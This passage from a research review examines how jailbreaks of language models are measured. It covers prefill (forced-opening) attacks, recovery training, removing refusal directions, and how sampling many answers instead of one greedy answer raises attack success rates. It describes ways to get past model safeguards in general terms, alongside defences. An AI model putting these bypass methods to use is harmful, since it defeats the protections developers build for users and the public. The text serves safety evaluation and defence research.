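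They offer two reasons why ordinary training ends up shallow. People who write example answers don't write refusals that begin with half a page of harmful instructions. And if a model always opens with a refusal while developers train it on feedback about its own answers, it never produces the harmful middle of an answer and is never penalised for one. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) add a third reason, that the learning signal weakens at later positions. They tested a correction that runs the chat model and its base model side by side and lowers the probability of tokens that the base model rates as more likely than the chat model does. With a forced opening of four tokens, the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. This is good evidence that the model's remaining similarity to its base model lets the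 harmful answer continue, but it doesn't show that a weak learning signal caused the similarity.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful openings. They used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, they trained the model to refuse at once. The other half of the time, the training text started with the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched abruptly to the refusal. Such text is incoherent, so ordinary training data rarely contains it. The researchers also included harmless requests paired with the model's own earlier answers to keep it useful.

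The table gives the ASR when the forced opening is the first part of a harmful answer.

| Forced tokens | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The original model's ASR was close to zero with no forced opening, so most of the rise came from the first five tokens. After recovery training, ASR hardly changes with the length of the opening. But all four lengths are within the range used in training, so the table can't show whether the model learned to recover in general or only from openings of up to about 100 tokens.

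Recovery training also helped against repeated sampling and attacks that change the prompt, including GCG. GCG's ASR on the same 330 requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. After the training, GCG still succeeded at least four times as often as any of the forced openings, although it had succeeded less often than forcing on the original model. The text that GCG adds evidently does more than produce an opening, which fits the finding that many GCG suffixes raise the success rate even after a forced opening.

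On one general test of helpfulness, recovery training lowered Llama-2's win rate against a reference model only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Later tests showed a larger loss of helpfulness. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared recovery training with other defences on five models and included 50 harmless requests that sound harmful. Llama3-8B answered 98% of them before recovery training and 26% after. Gemma2-9B answered all of them before and after, but it gained little protection, as its average ASR over six prompt-based attacks fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%. A developer who reports better recovery should therefore also report how often the model now refuses harmless requests.

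### Openings of hundreds of tokens

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) extended the curve to 2,500 forced tokens. Safety-trained models rarely write harmful answers that long, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to produce them, averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They took requests from four public sets, forced the first part of each harmful answer, and checked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens.

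On AdvBench, forcing 25 tokens cut the refusal rate of open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate still fell below 25% at 100 tokens. After 500 forced tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused 0% to 1.3% of the time across the four sets, while a recovery-trained version refused 47% to 61% of the time. Recovery training therefore still helped with openings well beyond 100 tokens, but its effect weakened as the openings got longer. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an arms race between the depth of the attack and the depth of the training.

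A little further training on harmless instructions also removed most of the protection. After 50 steps, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate at 100 forced tokens dropped from 90% to 10%. Developers often fine-tune a model for a new purpose, so a curve measured before fine-tuning may not describe the model that people end up using.

Other training methods try to extend the effect of safety training further into the response without relying on fixed recovery examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and measures how strongly this suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers at each position. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 2.7 times that of standard preference training, and the models also resisted forced openings better. Together, these results support the idea that the depth of safety training matters, although the staged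 schedule may also have changed other things.

Coalson and Hong's own method finds a direction in the model's internal activations that the model needs in order to refuse, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. They repeat this ten times so that refusal comes to depend on several independent mechanisms. The training uses no forced openings. To test it, they forced responses to 200 harmful requests to begin with the first 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 tokens of a standard affirmative opening. Averaged over the five models and five lengths, the training lowered the ASR from 49.6% to 21.7%.

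That average describes none of the models well, because both Gemma2 models and Qwen2.5-14B ended at or below 5.5% at every length, while Llama3-8B remained between 83.5% and 87.5%. Without Llama3-8B, the average after training would be about 6%. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need explicit training on forced openings.

### Fifty open-weight models

The largest study, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), covers 50 models whose weights anyone can download. It varied the kind of opening more than its length, using 23 kinds with five variants of each for every request. Most of the 179 requests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two judge models scored each answer, and an attack counted as successful only if both found strong, usable help.

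The attack success rate (ASR) approached 100% for nearly all the models, counting a request as a success if any of 115 attempts, covering every kind and variant of forced opening, produced a harmful answer. For a fair comparison, Struppek and colleagues also gave each model every request 115 times without a forced opening. Under that condition, DeepSeek-R1 still gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so forcing could add at most 17 percentage points. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more consistently without a forced opening, so their near-100% rates are much better evidence of the effect of forcing. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next was the most robust of the large recent models, with an ASR of 75%.

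With only the five variants of the kind of opening that worked best on each model, the success rate was over 90% for four of the six large models the study examined most closely, 74% for GLM-4.7 and about 32% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. Averaged over the six models, a general offer of help succeeded on 19.6% of requests, an affirmative opening that named the request on 47.1%, and the most effective kind on 73.7%. A model may therefore recover well from the standard opening and badly from another, just as its resistance to GCG depends on the target opening. A tester who reports a curve against t should state which family of openings it describes.

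Larger models generally did no better than smaller ones from the same family. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the result depended on where the tester put the opening. When Struppek and colleagues forced the start of the reasoning on the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss, the any-of-115 rate was 25%. When they skipped the reasoning and forced the start of the final answer, it was at least 99%. A tester who tried only one of these places could have found the model either fairly robust or almost defenceless.

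### Why the model carries on

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether small open models continue because they fail to detect that a request is harmful. A three-word forced opening cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state at the last token of the request separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer scored 0.975 on a scale from 0 to 1, while harmless requests scored 0.055.

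As Kwon points out, part of this result follows from how language models work. The state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so an opening that comes after the request cannot change how the model represents the request. The result is still informative because the model answered these requests even though it had represented them as clearly harmful.

Kwon then added the internal signal for harm back during the response. Adding it over the first half, which includes the forced words and about seven generated tokens, restored refusals on 42% of 100 requests. Adding it over the second half restored them on only 6%, even at double strength. Some of the early effect comes from any disturbance to the model. In a related run on requests not used to find the signal, the harm signal restored 42% of refusals and a random signal of the same size restored 13%.

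Another experiment tested the role of attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens to compute the next one. Kwon stopped the early generated tokens from attending to the forced opening. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful procedures fell from 51% to 18%. Removing the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, or blocking attention to the opening later in the answer, did not have this effect. Early attention to the forced opening therefore helps to sustain compliance, but most answers still contained no refusal when it was blocked, so it isn't the whole explanation.

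Kwon's results suggest that a forced opening works because the model continues the text in front of it, not because the opening switches off a safety mechanism. When Kwon repeated the attention experiment on the base model, which has no safety training, the share of harmful content fell from 64% to 25%. A 7-billion-parameter base model showed a similar drop. Safety training mainly affects what happens when the opening stops influencing the output. The chat model then tends to return to a refusal, while the base model's text gets worse. Kwon ran most of these interventions on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and repeated several on one with 3.8 billion, so it is uncertain how well the details apply to the largest models.

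*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracked internal signals through the forced opening. The study translated the model's internal state into words from its vocabulary and measured how strongly the state pointed to words of refusal and words about harm. Both signals weakened as the forced text went on. By its end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level found with harmless requests, but the harm signal had not. When an attack failed, the refusal signal was stronger during the rest of the answer. Yang and colleagues then built a defence that restores the refusal signal towards its strength before the forced text, and it substantially reduced the ASR. This result makes it more likely that the fading refusal signal helps to cause compliance.

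Zhang and colleagues found a simpler way to bring refusals back. Chat software puts a short marker before each answer to show that the model's turn has begun. The researchers inserted this marker again in the middle of a harmful answer and let the model write up to 20 more tokens. After 500 forced tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused 79% to 94% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 more than 95%. Safety training has taught these models to refuse just after the marker, and they can still do so deep into an answer. The method worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a small DeepSeek model.

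### What counts as staying on the path

A model that doesn't refuse may still give an incomplete or unfaithful answer, which isn't a success for the attack. Such answers remained common when Zhu and colleagues forced the standard opening. In Kwon's results, the measured success rate depended heavily on how success was defined. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 3% of requests after the forced opening, but only about half of its answers contained harmful procedures. A looser automatic check counted 94% of the answers without a refusal as coherent harmful content.

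If a model gives usable harmful detail and then refuses, safety has still failed because the user already has the detail. This is common in reasoning models. Struppek and colleagues found that several of them wrote organised harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. They counted these cases as successful attacks, which is right if the user can read the reasoning, as users of open-weight models always can.

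*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) notes that an answer may begin with an apology and still go on to harmful content. A tester who looks only at the first sentence can therefore misjudge both harmful answers and refusals.

Suppose a tester forces the opening of a model's answers to 100 requests. The model refuses 40 at once, gives harmful detail on 10 before refusing, evades 20, and completes the other 30. The ASR should be 40%, counting the 30 completions and the 10 late refusals. Searching the first few words of each answer for refusal phrases finds 40 refusals and gives an ASR of 60%. Searching each whole answer finds 50 and gives 50%. Only a judge that reads each answer to the end and assesses its content gets 40%.

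The main studies differ on exactly these points:

| Study | Forced text | How it counts the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | First 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer | GPT-4 judges whether the output is harmful |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tens to 2,500 tokens of a harmful answer | Refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens |
| Coalson and Hong | First 5 to 25 tokens of an affirmative opening | HarmBench's judge |
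| Struppek and colleagues | 115 openings per request | Two judges, answers of up to 4,096 tokens |

Zhang and colleagues' measure is the least informative about harm. It misses recoveries that come after 60 tokens, and it can't distinguish a harmful continuation from an evasive one. Their figures are best read as how often a model refuses early, and subtracting them from 100% doesn't give an ASR. In *EnJa*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already seen models answer a GCG attack with a compliant opening and then correct themselves. They judged 256 tokens of each answer, partly to catch corrections in its second half.

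The judge also needs a way to tell the forced text from the model's own. If the tester forces 500 tokens of harmful instructions and shows the judge the whole answer, the judge may call it harmful even if the model refused immediately afterward. Struppek and colleagues avoided this by showing their judges only the request and the model's continuation, but a continuation that starts in the middle of a list can be hard to interpret. The tester could instead show the judge the whole answer with the forced part clearly marked, and instruct it to assess only what the model added.

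Even a complete harmful answer may be worse than the model's usual work. Struppek and colleagues skipped the large gpt-oss model's reasoning and forced an opening on harmless mathematics problems. Its score fell from 96.2% by 10 to 54 points with almost every kind of opening. Qwen3-Next, which kept its reasoning, lost little or nothing with most openings. The researchers point out that many harmful requests call for facts more than reasoning, so the mathematics results may overstate how much less useful harmful answers become. The drop is still a reason to measure the quality of harmful answers as well as the model's willingness to give them.

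### Whether it matters for deployed models

Many services don't let users write the beginning of the model's answer, and someone using an ordinary chat window can't carry out this attack. For such a service, a high ASR with forced openings doesn't estimate what users can obtain.

However, some hosted models have accepted forced openings. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic offered the feature for Claude as a way to steer its answers, and Zhang and colleagues used openings of up to 500 tokens on Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. In 2026, Struppek and colleagues wrote that several providers' APIs support it. These reports don't establish which major providers still allow it in late 2026. A provider can withdraw the feature with any new model, so a tester has to check whether the exact model and interface being tested allow it.

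A provider also has defences that forcing an opening doesn't disable. The request is unchanged, so a filter that reads only the request works as well as before. The provider can also check the answer as the model writes it, for example by reinserting the turn marker. With open weights, users run the software themselves, so they can leave out these defences and can always force an opening, which takes very little code.

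People who have the weights can also remove the refusals altogether. Struppek and colleagues tested versions of three models from which others had edited out the internal refusal direction. With five answers per request and no forced opening, these versions had ASRs of 78.2%, 91.6% and 98.3%. Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning instead, and raised the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9% with only 100 harmful examples and six training steps. Better recovery from forced openings would therefore block the easiest way to misuse an open model, but anyone with a little more skill could still use other methods.

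The better argument for using the test on every model is that it can reveal shallow training that ordinary tests miss. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports that after safety training, results on standard jailbreak tests were close to saturation, which made it hard to tell methods apart. With a forced affirmative opening, the average ASR of conventionally trained models rose from about 6% to 65% for Gemma2-2B and from about 3% to 43% for Llama3.1-8B.

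How a model handles a forced opening poorly predicts how it will handle other attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, AutoDAN succeeded on 94% of requests against the recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B and 92% against the original, so better recovery gave no protection against AutoDAN. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep safety alignment is necessary but not sufficient for more robust defences.

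Coalson and Hong's Llama3-8B shows the reverse pattern. After their training, its average ASR over six prompt-based attacks was 0.5%, the lowest of their five models, but it still went on to give a harmful answer after more than 80% of forced openings. GCG, which searches for a prompt that makes the model produce such an opening, succeeded on only 1% of requests. The model seems to resist these attacks by not producing a compliant opening, so an attack that did get one might meet very little further resistance.

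## One greedy answer or many sampled answers

Suppose a model can respond to a prompt only with a refusal or a harmful answer, and its first token determines which. If the refusal has a probability of 60%, greedy decoding always produces it, and the tester reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. A tester who samples many answers finds that about 40% are harmful. If the harmful answer has a probability of 60% instead, greedy decoding gives an ASR of 100% and sampling gives about 60%. Greedy decoding therefore shows which outcome is more probable, but not by how much.

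When there are more than two possible openings, greedy decoding may not even show whether the model is more likely to refuse or to give a harmful answer. Suppose every refusal begins with "I", which has a 40% probability, and harmful answers begin with "Here" or "Sure", at 30% each. Greedy decoding picks "I" and the tester records a refusal, although 60% of sampled answers would be harmful.

Both examples assume a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the 40% in the first would be 31%.

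Across a whole test set, errors in the two directions can cancel out. Beyer and colleagues, whose paper on sampling-aware attacks is the main study of this question, found average success rates of 16.4% for greedy answers and 14.1% for single sampled answers across all their experiments, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.063). On average, then, one greedy answer per request was a fair substitute for one sampled answer. But it is a poor guide to any single request, and it doesn't show what happens when someone makes the same request fifty times.

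Greedy decoding can also make very different models look the same. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the 100 JailbreakBench requests without any attack, and all four had an ASR of 0% with greedy decoding. They then followed up to two of the most probable tokens at each position, eight tokens deep, had a judge model label each resulting text, and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The total was 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.4% for two Qwen2.5 models and 21.1% for Mistral-7B.

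Eight tokens are enough to show whether an answer starts to comply, but rarely enough to show whether it ends up harmful, so the 21.1% is not an ASR. The two are related, however. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full answers to each of 540 combinations of a request and a jailbreak template, and combinations with a higher total tended to produce harmful answers more often. The rank correlations were between 0.53 and 0.73 for the four models.

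### Spending a budget on prompts or on answers

Beyer and colleagues tested five attacks: GCG, its REINFORCE version, AutoDAN, PAIR, and BEAST. The targets were Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, and the Llama 2 7B model that Qi and colleagues had trained to recover from harmful openings. The researchers used the first 100 HarmBench requests and counted an answer as a success if StrongREJECT scored it above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

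The researchers first ran each attack in its usual form and kept the prompt from every step. Then they sampled many answers to each prompt, mostly at a temperature of 0.7, and judged them all. From these answers they could work out what an attacker would have found by stopping earlier or sampling more answers, without running the search again. The experiments produced more than five billion tokens.

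Their framework treats an attack as a way of dividing a fixed budget:

(steps × cost of a step) + (answers × cost of an answer) ≤ budget

GCG in its standard form uses almost all of its computation to optimize the prompt. Best-of-N, an attack from 2024, does no optimization. It randomly alters a request up to 10,000 times and samples one answer to each version. Beyer and colleagues asked which split between optimizing and sampling elicits the most harm for the same amount of computation.

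The answer depends on two amounts of computation, which are very unequal. The table gives the computation for one step of each attack, as a multiple of the computation needed to sample one 256-token answer.

| Attack | Cost of one step, in sampled answers |
|---|---|
| PAIR | 35 |
| BEAST | 45 |
| GCG | 92 |
| AutoDAN | 322 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 392 |

(The raw costs in the paper's appendix give ratios that differ from these by up to about 30%, so they are best taken as rough sizes.)

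GCG ran for 250 steps in these experiments, which took as much computation as generating 23,000 answers. Stopping one step early therefore frees enough computation for 92 more answers. An attacker who generates fifty answers after 249 steps uses less computation than one who generates a single answer after 250, so it is hard to object that sampling fifty answers requires a larger computing budget.

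At equal computation, adding samples raised the ASR by up to 37 percentage points. The attacks could also match the standard protocol's ASR with as little as one hundredth of the computation. Matching the harm that the standard protocol found took the least computation with far fewer attack steps and 100 to 200 sampled answers. For higher levels of harm, the best number of answers was at or near 500, the most that Beyer and colleagues tried, so the optimum may be higher. It made little difference whether they drew the answers all at the end, evenly throughout the attack, or over a block of late steps.

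The budget formula omits the computation used by the judge, which must evaluate 500 answers instead of one. Equal computation also doesn't mean equal time, because a computer generates many answers quickly only if it can process them in batches.

### Fifty tries and a different ranking

The next table gives the ASR for each model and attack, first with one try and then with fifty.

| Model | AutoDAN | BEAST | PAIR | REINFORCE-GCG | GCG |
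|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 61% / 96% | 9% / 27% | 18% / 44% | 37% / 84% | 25% / 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% / 96% | 21% / 52% | 12% / 36% | 37% / 68% | 32% / 65% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 1% / 8% | 1% / 3% | 1% / 5% | 4% / 13% | 3% / 12% |
| Llama 2 7B, recovery-trained | 1% / 4% | 0% / 4% | 2% / 12% | 12% / 54% | 6% / 37% |

Under GCG, Gemma 3 1B looks safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one try (25% versus 32%) but less safe with fifty (73% versus 65%). Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's rare but severely harmful answers.

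A ranking can reverse like this because the one-try rate combines how many requests a model is vulnerable on with how often it gives a harmful answer to each. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer each time it gets any request, while another always gives a harmful answer to 20% of the requests and never to the rest. With one try per request, the first model's ASR is 10% and the second's is 20%. With fifty tries, the first model's ASR rises to 99.5%, while the second's is still 20%. The first model is therefore safer if users ask only once, but not if attackers keep trying.

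The reversal in the experiment could have arisen by chance, since the gaps are only seven or eight points on 100 requests. GCG is also the only one of the five attacks that strictly reverses the order. Under BEAST, Llama 3.1 is the weaker model at both one and fifty tries, and under PAIR Gemma is. Two other results are similar to GCG's, though. Under REINFORCE-GCG, the models tie at one try, and Gemma is 16 points worse at fifty. In a separate comparison of GCG objectives in the same paper, Gemma's ASR is 20% against Llama's 37% at one try, and 87% against 79% at fifty. Gemma's resistance therefore seems likely to fall more than Llama's under repeated GCG attacks. Which model is safer overall depends on the attack as well as the number of tries.

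The effect is clearer for the two defended models, where more tries widen the gap but don't change the order. With one try, GCG succeeds on 3% of requests against the circuit breakers and 6% against the recovery-trained Llama 2, rates that a tester would have trouble telling apart. With fifty tries, the rates are 12% and 37%. On many requests, recovery training made harmful answers uncommon but didn't eliminate them, and one answer per request was too few to find them.

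### Fewer refusals, but not worse answers

To find out why sampling does so well against a search as compute-intensive as GCG's, Beyer and colleagues looked at how the judge's scores changed over the course of an attack. The scores fell into roughly three groups: refusals scored below 0.1, answers that complied but were incomplete or irrelevant scored between about 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers scored above 0.5.

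As GCG ran, the models refused less often. Among the answers that weren't refusals, the harmful share stayed nearly constant on every model except the recovery-trained Llama 2. In the formula that splits harm over openings, the search raised the probability of a compliant opening but had little effect on the probability that such an opening led to a harmful answer.

This is expected from GCG's loss, which rewards only the opening of an answer. But REINFORCE-GCG produced very similar curves, even though it rewards answers that a judge scores as harmful. The researchers first suspected a mismatch between judges, because HarmBench's judge had guided the attack and StrongREJECT had scored the results. They reran the attack with StrongREJECT in both roles, got similar results, and did not determine the cause.

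A change in the mix of requests may be part of the explanation. Early in an attack, the answers that aren't refusals come mostly from requests the model barely resists. Later, they also come from harder requests, where a compliant answer may more often be vague. The average could then stay flat even if the answers to each request were getting more harmful. We can't tell from the aggregate curves whether this happens.

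Some of the attacks hardly improved their prompts. Beyer and colleagues sampled fifty answers to the prompt from each step and compared the results with those from the first prompt. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR improved their prompts consistently. AutoDAN starts from hand-written templates that already worked very well on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, so it had little room to improve on those models. PAIR draws an answer at each of its 20 steps, and part of its success seems to come from these repeated chances rather than from better prompts. In an ordinary report of PAIR's ASR, all of that success would appear to come from rewriting the prompts.

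### An objective without a target opening

If an attacker can draw many answers, the search no longer has to make one particular answer likely. It could aim for variety instead. Beyer and colleagues tried this with an objective that names no opening and needs no judge during the search. It looks for the prompt that maximises the entropy of the model's first token:

entropy = −Σ P(token) × log P(token)

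where the sum runs over a set of allowed first tokens, which excludes tokens that would end the answer immediately, for example. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. With two possible tokens at 99% and 1%, it is 0.06 (using natural logarithms), and with both at 50% it reaches its maximum of 0.69. A model that is nearly certain to begin with a refusal has low entropy, so raising the entropy takes probability away from the refusal and gives it to other openings, whatever they happen to be. The refusal may remain the single most probable opening, in which case a tester who uses greedy decoding will see no change.

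The table compares this objective with the standard opening. Both used GCG's search for 250 steps.

| Model | Standard opening, 1 try | Entropy, 1 try | Standard opening, 50 tries | Entropy, 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 6% | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 79% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 2% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 2 7B, recovery-trained | 4% | 1% | 52% | 55% |

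With one try, the entropy objective does worse than the standard opening on all four models, so a researcher following the 2023 protocol would have discarded it. With fifty tries, it roughly matches the standard opening on the undefended models and the recovery-trained one. It also works faster. After only five steps, it reached 64% on Llama 3.1 with fifty tries, against 46% for the standard opening. Its answers are also closer to the model's usual style.

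Attack success on the recovery-trained Llama 2 rose from 1% at one try to 55% at fifty. Beyer and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to recover only from a certain kind of affirmative answer, and that the entropy objective produces other kinds. That may be true, but the standard opening reached 52% on the same model, so most of the effect comes from drawing fifty answers and very little from the new objective.

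The 1% is also probably too low. If every request had a 1% chance of a harmful answer, fifty independent tries would break 39.5% of them, and if the chances differed between requests while still averaging 1%, the figure would be lower. An any-of-50 rate of 55% from fixed prompts requires an average of at least 1.6%. With 100 requests and one answer each, 1% means a single harmful answer, and a model with a true rate of 2% or 3% could easily produce that by chance. (The GCG figures also differ between the paper's tables. For this model at fifty tries, one gives 37% and the other 52%, so small gaps in either deserve little weight.)

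### Matching the budgets

More tries raise the any-of-K rate of almost any attack, so a high any-of-K rate doesn't show that an attack is good. Suppose each answer has a 5% chance of success under attack A and a 50% chance under attack B, whatever the request. If A's inventors report an any-of-50 rate and B's inventors report a one-try rate, A scores 92% and B 50%, although B is ten times as likely to succeed on any given try.

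To compare attacks, a tester has to give them the same budget, which can be measured in queries or in computation. Queries may be the limit for someone attacking a hosted model, since each one costs money and may draw the provider's attention. For someone with the weights and a computer, the limit is computation. Beyer and colleagues report results matched in both ways, and the two can lead to different conclusions. For example, sampling fifty answers takes fifty times as many queries as sampling one, but adds only about half a step's worth of computation to a GCG run.

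A step or an answer takes less computation on a smaller model, so with the same amount of computation, an attacker could run roughly ten times as many steps against Gemma 3 1B as against Llama 3.1 8B. Beyer and colleagues therefore divided the computation by the number of parameters when they compared models directly.

With a very large K, the success rate can stop distinguishing between models. Kapoor and colleagues also tried 18 jailbreak templates on each request and counted a request as broken if any template ever produced a harmful answer. Three of the four models reached 100%. The highest probability of a harmful answer under any template still separated Mistral-7B, at 78%, from the two Qwen models, both at 91%. Without an attack, Mistral had been by far the worst of the four.

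Some researchers worry about the opposite error, that one lucky success makes an attack look better than it is. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, propose counting a jailbreak only if it succeeds on all of k attempts. For a prompt with a 40% chance of success per answer, the any-of-ten rate is 99.4% and the all-of-ten rate is 0.01%. Both rates are legitimate, the first for describing an attacker who needs one good answer and the second for describing how dependable the prompt is.

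In experiments with four attacks and five models, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 points. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero. It therefore came from randomness in the judge's verdicts, and the experiment doesn't show how consistently the models gave harmful answers.

Beyer and colleagues' results are also limited to Gemma and Llama models with no more than about 8 billion parameters. They relied on a single automatic judge, and sampling more answers gives it more chances to mistake a harmless one for a harmful one, although the gains from sampling largely remained after a correction based on hand labels. They also sampled in only one way. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, report that seemingly minor changes to the decoding settings can greatly change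 how vulnerable a model appears, so the gap between one try and fifty may be larger or smaller on a service with different settings.

### How many answers are enough

Luo and Gowda (2026) recommend sampling about three answers per request in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection in Large Language Models*. They drew one to five answers to JailbreakBench requests from small models, including DistilGPT2, two Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and a Gemma model. The observed success rate rose with the number of answers, and most of the increase came by the third.

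The study adds evidence that one answer misses harm, but it's weak support for stopping at three. Simple rules did the judging, by looking for refusals and for text that resembles instructions. The number of successes was tiny, with 16 harmful outputs from DistilGPT2 and four from Gemma in the analysis at three answers. And the gain from each extra try shrinks by construction. For a single prompt, try number K adds

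p × (1 − p)^(K − 1)

to the any-of-K rate, which gets smaller as K grows even when most of the harm is still undiscovered. With p = 0.02, three tries find a harmful answer 6% of the time and fifty find one 64% of the time. A curve that ends at five can't show whether it has levelled off. Estimating the rest of the curve from a few answers takes a statistical model of how the requests differ.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, also arrives at three answers for some purposes, but measures a different quantity. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests, with no attack added, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. For 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the answers did not all get the same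 label.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer had the same label as the majority of the 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three answers did so 95.1% of the time. When a single answer differed from the majority, it was sometimes a refusal of a request the model usually answers and sometimes the reverse. But a majority label is designed to ignore rare harmful answers. If a model refuses a request 17 times and complies three times, its majority label is "refuse", while its any-of-20 result is a success for the attacker. Three answers may be enough to establish a model's usual behavior but far too few to detect occasional compliance.

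In Larsen's data, this matters even without an attack. The model complied at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, or 13%. For half of these, an attacker could expect to need at most two tries. Many of the unstable requests concerned copyrighted text, where it's debatable how much harm an answer does, so the 13% is not a rate of dangerous answers.

### When one greedy answer will do

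Greedy decoding still makes sense for a service that runs at temperature zero, because greedy answers are what its users get. A harmful greedy answer also proves that the prompt can jailbreak the model, and it takes little compute to generate. If the greedy answer is a refusal, more answers are needed to show that the model resists the prompt.

Greedy answers can also be good enough for finding broad patterns across many prompts. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested whether a model's internal harmfulness score predicts which jailbreaks succeed. The main results used one greedy answer per prompt, and the researchers later checked them against five sampled answers. They measured the probability that a successful jailbreak has a higher score than a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Llama, this was 0.22 with the greedy answers, 0.25 when any of the five sampled answers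 counted as a success, and 0.20 when a majority was required. Successful jailbreaks tended to score lower than failed ones under all three methods, so the greedy answers led to the same conclusion as the sampled ones.

The same check overturned the finding that jailbreaks were highly specific to each model. With greedy answers, a jailbreak worked on some of the three target models but not others for 64% of the goals. The researchers then pooled the sampled answers for each goal, shuffled them among the models to remove any real difference between the models, and compared one answer per model. The outcomes still differed 54% of the time, so random variation alone would produce about 85% of the apparent disagreement. A single answer per prompt was enough to show a trend over many prompts, but too noisy for comparing individual outcomes.

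### Temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Greedy decoding often gives different answers when a test is repeated, even though repeatability is the usual argument for using it. Larsen ran it five times on each request, on the same type of hardware. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers on 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so on 17.6%.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends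 on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can change a user's answer.

These tiny differences can determine which token ranks first when the top two are almost equally probable, and one different token can change the rest of the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of graphics processors also change greedy answers, and that reasoning models are especially sensitive because a small early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that the output can change depending on whether a prompt is decoded alone or in a batch. In a jailbreak test, the prompts most affected are those where refusal and compliance are nearly tied, and the greedy score on such a prompt can jump from 0% to 100%.

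Most changes in wording don't change the label. In Larsen's greedy runs, a single answer had the same label as the majority of five greedy answers 98.7% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. That figure measures only how consistent the labels are across greedy answers, and a model that refuses 51% of the time when sampled could score just as well. Across the four models, between 5% and 12% of requests received more than one label at temperature zero. Some of this variation came from the judge, which ran at its default temperature and sometimes gave identical answers different labels.

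Commercial services can also give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. The answers matched exactly in 98.5% of comparisons for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

Testers may not be able to request greedy decoding on some newer hosted models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can return an error if they set the temperature. Forced openings can also return an error. A tester who wants to compare such a model with an open one has to sample from both, and the result then depends on the number of answers sampled per request.

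## Comparing a one-try rate with a best-of-392 rate

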